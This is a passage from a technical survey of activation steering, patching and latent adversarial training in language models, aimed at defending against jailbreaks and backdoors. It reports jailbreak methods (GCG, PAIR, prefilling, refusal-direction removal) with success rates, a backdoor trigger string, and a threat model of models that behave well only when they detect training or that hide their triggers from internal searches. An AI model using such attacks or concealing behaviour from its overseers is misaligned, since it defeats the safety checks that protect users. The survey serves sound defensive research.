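| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well on the first three kinds of pathway, but these pathways all push individual neurons outside their natural range, which is what the test detects. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check. For silent units, clamping is almost the same as switching the planted units off, which is how they defined a wrong-mechanism success.

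The in-range pathways are a harder test. Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models, since no single neuron does anything unusual. With fitting first, scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. Fitting did not help enough on the gender task, where the score was 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen.

The test covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, so the drop in preference is an imperfect measure of what the unusual values contributed.

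### Why optimisation finds hidden pathways

DAS is especially prone to this problem because its training rewards only the predicted answer. If a hidden pathway changes the answer more easily than the normal mechanism does, gradient descent will tend to find a direction that uses the hidden pathway. In the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways. The planted units accounted for most of the shift towards the answer in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model.

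In the agreement task, where the normal signal is stronger, the pathways accounted for at most 7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. All these edits were to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend patching, so following that recommendation doesn't remove the risk.

Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the genuine direction or the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, so any success had to come from something else. On the gender task, it still succeeded 8% to 26% of the time with these three kinds of pathway, and 76% to 100% of those successes were mainly due to the planted units. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a model's own mechanism if an optimiser chose the direction.

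In GPT-2, penalising DAS for unusual activations in later layers largely prevented this. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on planted units.

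### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planting a hidden pathway tests how well a detector works when one exists, but doesn't measure how often one occurs naturally. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the original models and counted the successes that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that unusual neuron values supply more than a typical natural preference. For full patching, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, such successes made up at most 0.8% of the total in any model and task.

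Restricted DAS was a more demanding test. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the genuine direction and the most variable one excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes scored above 1. This is probably because the model stores the relevant information in more directions than the two excluded. That explanation supports Wu and colleagues' view that such successes need not be illusions.

Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result. On the agreement task, about 30% of restricted DAS successes scored above 1, both with one variable direction excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). On the gender task, 10 of 71 did with one excluded and 8 of 69 with four. All of these cases came from edits to the last token at layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. Unlike most successes through planted pathways, they were far from the manifold, at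 2.5 to 7 times the distance of full patches at the same place.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows Qwen's true mechanism and compensation by later layers can inflate the score. The near-absence of such cases in GPT-2 and Pythia is also limited evidence that they don't occur there, because the threshold can miss them. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through combinations of neurons that each stayed in range.

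## Learning the distribution of activations and projecting edits back onto it

Steering and patching often move activations away from the ones that ordinary text produces. One remedy is to learn the distribution of natural activations and move each edited activation back towards the region where natural ones are common. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model trained on one billion residual-stream activations. Here "on-manifold" is used in its statistical sense, to mean in a region of high density.

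### Training a diffusion model on activations

Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic data, usually images. Luo and colleagues ran web text through Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and collected the residual stream at a middle layer. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take an activation z₀, rescaled so that every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
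2. Draw a vector of Gaussian noise ε and a random number t between 0 and 1.
3. Mix the two: z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.
4. Give the network the mixture and t, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error ‖û(z(t), t) − (ε − z₀)‖², where û is its output.

Many combinations of activation and noise give the same mixture. The best prediction is the average of ε − z₀ over all of them, weighted towards common activations, so the network has to learn which activations are common. Generating a new activation starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves to t = 0 in small steps. Each step from t to a lower t′ adds û·(t′ − t), where û is the network's prediction.

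Unlike an SAE, this method does not assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions, but it needs a large network. The biggest one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama had 3.3 billion parameters and modeled the activations of only one layer.

Luo and colleagues compared their model with SAEs on Fréchet distance and added loss. The Fréchet distance between two sets of activations with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂ is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). The floor in the table is this distance between two samples of real activations. Added loss is the increase in the language model's prediction error when it runs on reconstructed activations.

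| Measure | Floor | Diffusion model | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 1B model | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Fréchet distance, 8B model | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |
| Added loss, 8B model | 0 | 0.051 | 0.198 |

The SAEs had the easier task on the first measure, because they reconstructed real activations while the diffusion model started from noise. The diffusion model's excess over the floor was 82% smaller than the SAE's on the 1B model, but only 23% smaller on the 8B model.

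A low Fréchet distance shows only that means and covariances match. The artificial activations of Finlayson and colleagues matched on both and would have scored close to the floor, yet the language model's layers processed them differently from real ones. The added loss tests more directly whether later layers can use the activations, but it depends on how much noise is added. For this test, Luo and colleagues mixed each real activation with an equal part of noise and had the diffusion model remove it. With less noise, more of the original would have survived and the added loss would presumably have been lower.

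### Editing, adding noise and denoising

The correction adapts a technique from image editing, in which a diffusion model turns a crude collage into a realistic picture. For activations, it has four steps:

1. Add the steering vector, which gives h + αv.
2. Rescale the result and mix it with an equal part of Gaussian noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
3. Run the diffusion model from t = 0.5 down to t = 0 in 20 steps.
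4. Undo the rescaling and let the language model continue from the corrected activation.

The noise blurs the details of the edit, and the diffusion model fills in details common in natural activations. Adding more noise corrects the edit more strongly but preserves less of it.

A simple case shows which edits survive. Suppose that activations follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, that they vary with standard deviation s along some direction, and that the diffusion model has learned this perfectly. At t = 0.5, the correction then keeps on average a share s/√(1 + s²) of any step in that direction. If s = 1, it keeps 71%, so a step of 6 becomes 4.2. If s = 0.1, it keeps 10%, and the same step becomes 0.6. (Rescaling sets the standard deviation of each coordinate to 1, but directions that combine several coordinates can still vary much less.)

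Both corrected activations are still outliers, at about 4 and 6 standard deviations from the mean. "Projection" is therefore a loose name for the procedure, which moves an activation towards the manifold but doesn't necessarily place it there. With t = 0.8, the activation would be closer, but only 24% of the first step would remain.

### Why strong steering degrades text

Luo and colleagues applied the correction to steering with 500 SAE directions, three persona vectors (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and a positive-sentiment vector. In each case, the corrected text was more fluent than uncorrected text that expressed the concept equally strongly. For the evil persona, for example, corrected text at a steering strength of 3 was as fluent as uncorrected text at a strength of 2. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

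Steered with the sentiment vector and asked to continue "as a young child,", the model repeated "I was a very good student" over and over. With stronger steering and the correction, it wrote that it had always been fascinated by the story of a little girl born with a disability.

Some of the damage from strong steering therefore comes from pushing activations into regions they rarely reach on ordinary text, rather than from the concept itself. A correction that preserved the sentiment helped, which would not have happened if the extremely positive state were what caused the repetition. The added noise might reduce repetition on its own, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because diffusion models trained with more compute improved steering further at the same noise level.

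*Why Steering Works* (2026) builds the same idea into a formula that multiplies the effect of steering by a "validity" factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the activation moves away from the manifold. The formula assumes this decline, and the correction tests it by changing how typical an activation is while keeping much of the edit.

Steering probably has other problems besides leaving the manifold. At the matched strengths of 2 and 3, the evil persona's fluency score was 34 out of 100. When the corrected model was steered towards proper nouns and dates and asked to solve a cubic equation, it invented a history of a "supercomputer equation".

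### A gain that did not last

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tested the method on ESM-2, a family of models that predict amino acids in a protein as a language model predicts words. They steered a small ESM-2 model to raise or lower a protein's hydrophobicity, charge or instability. With the correction, steering up and steering down had clearly different effects on all three properties at most strengths, whereas without it the effects barely differed except at the greatest strength.

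The correction also shifted these properties without steering, so Hinjos and Urcelay subtracted that shift from their results. Anyone who uses the correction needs this control, since part of an apparent steering effect may come from the diffusion model.

Hinjos and Urcelay used the diffusion model's loss to measure how typical an activation was. One correction made a steered activation more typical, although the same diffusion model was used for both the correction and the measurement. The improvement disappeared once the protein was finished. They steered the protein model through 30 rounds of rewriting, each covering a tenth of the positions, and then ran the finished sequence through the unsteered model. The resulting activations were no more typical than those from uncorrected steering, and the predicted folding was equally mediocre. They attribute this to the amount of rewriting rather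 than to the diffusion model.

The activations in this last test came from actual amino-acid sequences, so they were input-reachable even though the diffusion model rated them as unusual.

### Typical activations in impossible places

The diffusion model can also treat an activation as natural when no prompt produces it. A corrected activation, like a steered one, will almost surely match no prompt's state exactly. The more practical difficulty is that the model processes each token's activation separately. An activation typical of Portuguese poetry could therefore count as natural in the middle of an English contract, although no contract would produce it there. The correction also draws separate noise for each position, so neighbouring activations may not be consistent with each other.

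Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the restriction to one layer and the fact that the diffusion model receives information about the unedited activation only through the noisy mixture. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar model that also takes a written description of the desired behaviour as input. This lets one model steer towards many behaviours, but describing a behaviour still doesn't establish that the current prompt could lead to it.

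In interpretability research, the correction may also remove the effect under study. In the Gaussian example, it erased 90% of a step along a direction in which natural activations hardly vary. A model's response to a rare trigger phrase might lie in such a direction. If a patch stops working after the correction, it may have depended on an artifact, or the correction may have deleted a real signal. Researchers can at least measure how much of the edit remains. If the patch still works, its mechanism remains uncertain, because Liu and Chen found that hidden pathways can operate close to the manifold.

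### Steering along a curve

When a researcher knows which concept an edit should change, a simpler way to keep the edited activations near natural ones is to move along the curve or surface where the natural ones lie. Here, "manifold" has its geometric meaning and refers to that curve or surface.

For example, if the loop of weekday activations were a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, while the path around the circle would go through Tuesday and Wednesday.

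In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found such a curve in the activations of Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. The activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 lay along this curve.

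They then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. When they steered in a straight line towards the average activation for 700, the predictions reached the right mean but became much more spread out. Steering along the curve mostly preserved the spread.

The wider spread under straight-line steering may reflect a state of uncertainty similar to one that the model enters without steering. When the numbers in an unsteered prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions also spread out, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Such a state is off the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but it isn't necessarily unnatural for the model.

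Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along this curve, or along a straight line between the same endpoints, and recorded the model's answer probabilities.

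They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary answer probabilities. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when the sets are identical. The table gives the total distance from this curve over a whole path, so lower values mean more natural behaviour.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
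| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the answers about 2.8 times closer to ordinary ones than steering along the straight path did. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between nonadjacent days on the straight path. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together became more likely than any single answer of the correct type.

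Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The paths they found matched the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports the link between the two curves. However, they limited the search to 32 directions chosen from natural activations, so it could not have found a very different path that worked equally well.

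These methods need a concept whose values have a known order, such as the days of the week, and refusal has no obvious order of this kind. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need for labels by learning the manifold from activations. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies curved paths to safety-related behaviours in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. It changes only the part of an activation that lies along its fitted manifold and then adds the remainder back, so the full activation can still be off the manifold.

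### How SAEs divide up a curve

An SAE might seem to offer a ready-made description of these curves. Bhalla and colleagues define the ideal case, which they call capture. An SAE captures a manifold if one small group S of its directions is enough to reconstruct every activation x on the manifold to within a tolerance ε:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the directions i in S

When an SAE uses the same group of directions for the whole manifold, the coefficients zᵢ change smoothly as x moves along it. An SAE can also use different groups of directions for different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering if the groups hardly overlap, and dilution if they overlap a lot but no small group covers the whole manifold.

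Five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution, meaning that they used many more directions to reconstruct a manifold than its dimension required. On the manifold representing years, some SAE directions responded to the final digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

This helps explain why steering with a single SAE direction often fails. Strengthening the direction for one stretch of a curve pushes the activation off the curve, because moving to the next stretch would also require weakening some directions and activating others.

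### SAEs as a defence against adversarial prompts

In 2026, two groups used SAEs to protect models from adversarial prompts. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal inserted a pretrained SAE at one layer of a language model, so that later layers received only the SAE's reconstruction of that layer's activations. They left the model's weights unchanged and let the attacker optimise against the model with the SAE in place.

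Both of their main attacks add a string of optimised tokens to a harmful request. One uses gradients to choose the tokens, and the other builds the string step by step from the most promising candidates. The table gives median success rates across six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. For attacks taken from another model, the last column covers cases where both models have an SAE.

| Attack optimised against | Method | Without SAE | With SAE |
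|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Gradient | 55.0% | 19.05% |
| The same model | Stepwise | 19.35% | 9.7% |
| Another model | Gradient | 8.75% | 2.65% |
| Another model | Stepwise | 15.25% | 5.35% |

There were exceptions to the medians. In Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE raised the success rate from 12.4% to 17.0% for the stepwise attack and from 18.8% to 26.1% for harmful requests with no attack string. On collections of ready-made adversarial prompts, the benefit depended on which classifier judged success. With an SAE, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another, a drop well within the margin of error.

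Saiyed and colleagues argue that the SAE forces activations through a narrow bottleneck, which makes a working attack string harder to find. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient search progressed more slowly and ended with a higher loss. However, a harder search does not mean there are fewer attacks to find. Strings optimised against the defended Llama model for 1,500 steps instead of 500 worked on the undefended version 64% of the time, up from 24%, so the shorter search had evidently stopped before finding the strongest strings it could. In image research, stronger attacks have often defeated defences of this kind. The stepwise attack's success rate also dropped, though, and because that attack uses no gradients, the drop is some evidence that the same would not happen here.

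Staying on the manifold explains the benefit poorly. In Gemma-2-9B, attacks optimised against the undefended model succeeded 0.9% of the time when the SAE used about 11 directions per activation and 21.2% when it used about 310. SAEs that use fewer directions generally reconstruct activations less accurately, so the SAE gave the most protection where it probably distorted activations most. It may discard information that the attack depends on.

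It may also discard useful information. Luo and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions noticeably increase a model's prediction error on ordinary text. Saiyed and colleagues judge normal behaviour mainly by how often harmful requests succeed without an attack string, which does not test general ability.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, did measure general ability. Their defence compares the SAE coefficients for a harmful request on its own with those for the same words inside an adversarial prompt. It selects directions whose coefficients shift consistently and pushes those coefficients back by the average shift. It then adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, so the activation keeps the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

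The SAE's decoder is linear apart from a constant, so the whole operation reduces to

h′ = h + αΔD

where Δ is zero for the directions that were not selected, D is the SAE's dictionary and α sets the strength. The defence adds the same vector to every activation, which makes it ordinary steering with a carefully chosen direction. Nothing in it moves an activation back to the manifold.

On all four models tested, it still worked better than steering with a vector computed directly from activations. It also generalised to types of attack that were not used to select the directions, including one in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. Good protection often required tens to hundreds of SAE directions, as one might expect if SAEs spread each concept across many directions.

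Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning, mostly held up even with large gains in safety. The main drawback was that the models followed ordinary instructions less reliably as Assogba and colleagues strengthened the defence.

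## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes a model's activations only during training, whereas an SAE defence has to change them every time the model runs. An automated search finds a perturbation of the hidden activations that makes the model misbehave, and developers adjust the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. Developers mostly use LAT to protect against adversarial prompts, although almost all the perturbed states used in training are ones that no prompt produces.

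### The containment argument

Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, but it may be possible to test it on a larger set of activations that is easier to search. Let f be the model's layers up to some point and g the layers after it, so that a prompt x produces the activations f(x) and then the behaviour g(f(x)). Let S be a set of activations that includes f(x) for every prompt x. If g behaves well on all of S, the model behaves well on every prompt. This holds even though no prompt produces most of the activations in S. S is easier to search because the search can follow gradients, which a search through prompts can't.

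Evan Hubinger described relaxed adversarial training in 2019. As Jermyn (2022) summarises it in *Latent Adversarial Training*, developers using ordinary adversarial training search for inputs on which the model does badly, while in the relaxed version they search for distributions of inputs, or for more general evidence that the model could do badly. The method is "relaxed" in the mathematical sense that it drops a constraint, here the requirement that the search return an actual input.

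Jermyn proposed a version of adversarial training that edits activations. It is meant to address models that behave well in training only because they recognise that they are being trained. A program called the Surgeon edits the internal state of the model, called the Agent, to maximise the Agent's loss, and the Agent is trained to behave well despite the edits. If the Agent misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem, no developer can write the input that triggers the misbehaviour, but the Surgeon only needs to find the internal change that the input would cause.

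A Surgeon that can edit activations without limits can always make the model fail. If the model is meant never to write the word "kill", for example, the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations straight towards that word. Jermyn suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it edit only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each edit.

One commenter on the proposal pointed out that it assumes bad behaviour is a fairly continuous function of the internal state, so that small edits reveal it. Another described a case where this fails. In it, a single activation stays near 0 until the model sees the factors of a certain huge number, then jumps to 100, and the model misbehaves whenever the activation is above 50. If each edit is capped at 5, the Surgeon can't raise the activation above 50 directly. It has to find many small edits to earlier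 activations that together imitate the right factors, which may be as hard as factoring the number. This commenter suggested limiting the total size of the edits instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large edit or many small ones.

A third reader asked why training would not push the Agent to scramble its internals until the Surgeon could no longer find the switch. Jermyn conceded that training creates this pressure but hoped the Agent would become robust instead. Jermyn also thought that LAT could not fix a model already skilled at deception, so developers would have to use it from the start.

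### When the perturbations cover the inputs

S is usually a collection of balls of radius ε around the activations of the training prompts. The containment premise is then that the activations of every adversarial input fall inside one of these balls.

The premise can hold for images. Suppose an attacker may change an image by a distance of at most r, and any such change moves the activations at some layer by at most Lr. Then a ball of radius Lr around the original activations contains everything the attacker can cause at that layer, and robustness throughout the ball would guarantee robustness to the attack.

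A bound of ε on the change in activations generally fails for prompts, because nothing limits how far an attacker may change them. Developers could make ε larger, but the training targets would soon contradict each other, because the later layers, g, receive no information about the prompt except the activations. If the ball around a request for a bomb recipe grows until it includes the state for a cake recipe, developers are training g to refuse in a state where it should help.

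Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that successful adversarial prompts move a model's activations towards those of harmless requests. The ball of perturbations used in training therefore has to extend far enough in that direction to cover the attacks, but not so far that it includes the activations of harmless requests.

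LAT therefore needs some other justification in language models. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks, but they rely mainly on the idea that hidden layers represent concepts in a compressed and abstract form. A search there may activate the circuitry behind a failure even if nobody knows which input would. They use latent perturbations to train a model that copes with trojans, jailbreaks and new kinds of attack, and they state that resisting the perturbations is not itself the goal.

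### The training loop

The objective in its basic form is

min over θ of Σ max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with each ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's weights, yᵢ is the desired reply to prompt xᵢ and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the adversary's problem and the outer minimum is the model's. A typical implementation alternates between them:

1. Run a batch of prompts up to the chosen layer and store the activations.
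2. Hold the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent to find a δ for each prompt that makes the desired reply unlikely.
3. Hold every δ fixed and update the weights to make the desired reply likely again.
4. Train on some ordinary conversations without perturbations, so that the model keeps its general abilities.

Assogba and colleagues used LAT as a baseline for their SAE defence. They perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, limited δ to a length of 6.0, and ran 16 rounds of search before every four weight updates. The procedure took 500 steps and trained only a small set of added weights.

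### Training without a named failure

Casper and colleagues used this untargeted form, in which the adversary only tries to spoil the desired answer. They planted trojans (hidden triggers that cause a fixed wrong response) in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the hidden layer. For text, their ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings rather than the text itself.

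LAT's gains were largest in an image classifier, ResNet-50, where it perturbed the last activations before pooling. The area under a curve measured the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness. LAT improved that area by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of an image, the advantage was 1.5%. In a text classifier that looks for descriptions of injuries, where LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24, the advantage was about 1% for both human-written attacks and trojans.

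LAT had mixed results in Llama-2-7B-chat. Casper and colleagues taught the model undesirable text and trojans, then tried to make it forget both by training it only on desirable text, with LAT perturbing layer 4 of 32. LAT removed undesirable text better than embedding attacks did on the first of two datasets, and about equally well on the second. It removed trojans less well than embedding attacks on the first dataset and better on the second, although the trojans were the same. Each of the three methods (LAT, embedding attacks and random noise) entrenched the trojans further under some settings.

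Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they warn that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and that ε is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. In their experiments, random perturbations generally did worse than LAT, as in Kumari and colleagues' image experiments. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes a defence based on random perturbations, because it needs no search. The defence adds random vectors to selected layers for only 20 training steps, then blends the new weights with the old ones to protect general ability.

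### Training against a named failure

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. Each training example has a harmful request, a refusal c and a harmful reply r. The adversary minimises

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

where both probabilities depend on δ. The first term makes the harmful reply likely and the second makes the refusal unlikely. The model then minimises the same expression with r and c swapped. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound, and only at the positions of the prompt. They left the reply's positions alone because the adversary and the model train on different replies.

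The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to it.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
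| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The last column includes attacks on the embeddings as well as the hidden layers, so the hidden-layer attacks don't account for all of the improvement. In Llama-2-7B-chat, refusal training with embedding attacks alone lowered PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Perturbing the hidden layers as well could lower these rates by only a few more points.

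LAT took far less compute than searching for adversarial prompts. It required about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2, which runs GCG throughout training, required about 6,600 times as many. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others. A person could still find weaknesses in the hardened Llama-3 model by hand. In one successful prompt, the user posed as a student and asked about the history of Molotov cocktails, then how to make one.

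The strongest evidence for Jermyn's idea comes from experiments on models with backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret trigger appeared. Without using the triggers, they fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. A reward model scored the safety of the replies. With the trigger "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, the average score was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after preference training with LAT. LAT improved the score with the trigger in all five models but slightly lowered the score without it in most of them.

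Like the Surgeon, the adversary caused the bad behaviour without access to the input that triggers it. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the bad behaviour was, and nobody had trained these models to hide it from a search of their activations. The team also used LAT to help models unlearn dangerous knowledge.

### Training against a shift that prompts cause

Yu and colleagues instead started from what adversarial prompts do to activations. They ran four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, kept the prompts that worked, and measured the average shift in last-token activations from the original request to its adversarial version. The shift pointed away from the refusal direction, which is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, far more than chance would explain. When they reset the activations along the refusal direction to their usual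 value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding the refusal direction can induce refusal by itself. Restoring it might therefore defeat an attack that had worked in some other way. But together with the measured shift, the result is good evidence that suppressing this direction is a large part of how these attacks succeed.

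Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation, because it ranked near the top when they compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length. This comparison is weak evidence, since language models barely respond to most random directions.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the adversary's search with one perturbation, which removes the refusal direction from the activations. Every four steps, ReFAT recomputes this direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. In half of the training passes on harmful requests, it subtracts the direction from the activations in roughly the last three quarters of the layers and trains the model to refuse anyway. Because the direction is recomputed throughout training, moving refusal to another single direction would not make the perturbation ineffective. ReFAT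 needs no gradient search, so it takes about a tenth as much compute as LAT.

The table compares ReFAT with the LAT version of Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Attack success is averaged across three classifiers trained to recognise harmful replies.

| Test | Original | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 10.4% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| GCG | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
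| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.24 | 6.54 | 6.98 |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 63.8% | 65.2% |

Each kind of perturbation gave better results on some measures. LAT, whose adversary may choose any direction within its bound, did better against GCG and direct requests. ReFAT did better against PAIR and lost less general ability. ReFAT also did far better when Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction, but it trains on that perturbation. The two models also had different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation.

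PAIR still succeeded against the LAT model 20.7% of the time in these tests, compared with 3.3% in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different classifiers and attacker models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gain from LAT was also proportionally smaller in the later test.

The attacks that got past ReFAT suggest that training against one observed activation shift is too narrow. Some GCG strings made the model answer in Italian or heavy slang, and it was then less sensitive to harmful content. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions.

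### Widening or limiting the search

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that both methods cover too narrow a range of harmful replies. Targeted LAT trains against a fixed harmful reply to each request, and removing the refusal direction tends to produce plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks lead to role play, hypothetical stories, code and answers in other languages. Their adversary instead learns several directions at once. It adds each one at an early layer and measures the average shift c at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these shifts.

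Maximising the nuclear norm favours shifts that are large and different from each other. Two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones have a norm of 2. Averaging over requests also favours directions that have the same effect on many of them. The formula does not measure harm, so the search could in principle find shifts that only produce nonsense. Chen and colleagues report that the search produced a wider range of harmful replies while remaining an effective attack, and that training against it made models more robust to jailbreaks.

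Researchers have put less effort into keeping the perturbations close to real activations. Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to the smallest and largest values in the current batch, which rules out extreme numbers but still allows combinations of values that never occur. They also tried measuring the length of δ relative to how much each neuron normally varies, and found no clear difference. In one unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues limited δ in a rescaled space where natural activations vary equally in every direction. None of these methods confines the search to SAE directions or to a learned model of activations like the diffusion model of Luo and colleagues. Such a tight limit could exclude the unusual states that some adversarial prompts produce.

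### Resisting prompts but not steering

Mishra and colleagues found that the LAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 0% of harmful requests under the "Here" attack, which acts through the prompt, compared with 93% for the original model. Under steering, which edits activations, it answered 91%, compared with 99% for the original. The LAT model hardly resisted the activation edit, even though it had been trained to withstand perturbed activations.

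The 0% is partly due to elements of the training other than the perturbations. The "Here" attack is easy to defend against because it prefills only a single token, and in the tests of Sheshadri and colleagues, refusal training without perturbations had already cut the success of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%. The training that produced the 0% also penalises harmful text directly.

Steering also differs from the training perturbations in where it is applied. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations only in the prompt, while Mishra and colleagues add their vector at every position, including each new token of the reply. The model was therefore not trained to resist an edit that continues while it generates the reply.

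The size of the edit may matter too. LAT trains for good behaviour only under perturbations within the bound ε, and the steering vector is the full difference between two mean activations. If that vector is longer than ε, the model is failing outside the range it was trained on. Researchers could test this by gradually raising the steering strength and checking whether the model keeps refusing up to ε and stops beyond it.

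The measure of success is also crude, since a garbled answer or an unusually worded refusal would lack the stock refusal phrases and count as compliance. Yu and colleagues used stricter classifiers and found that removing the refusal direction succeeded 45.0% of the time in the LAT model and 53.3% in the original. These rates are much lower than those of Mishra and colleagues, but LAT again reduced success by only about eight points.

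The contrast with prompts therefore still holds under a better measure, but it is weaker. According to the same classifiers, LAT cut the success of GCG by two thirds, of PAIR by less than a third, and of human-written jailbreaks by about an eighth. Resistance to one simple prompt attack is little evidence of resistance to the others.

### A more effective refusal vector

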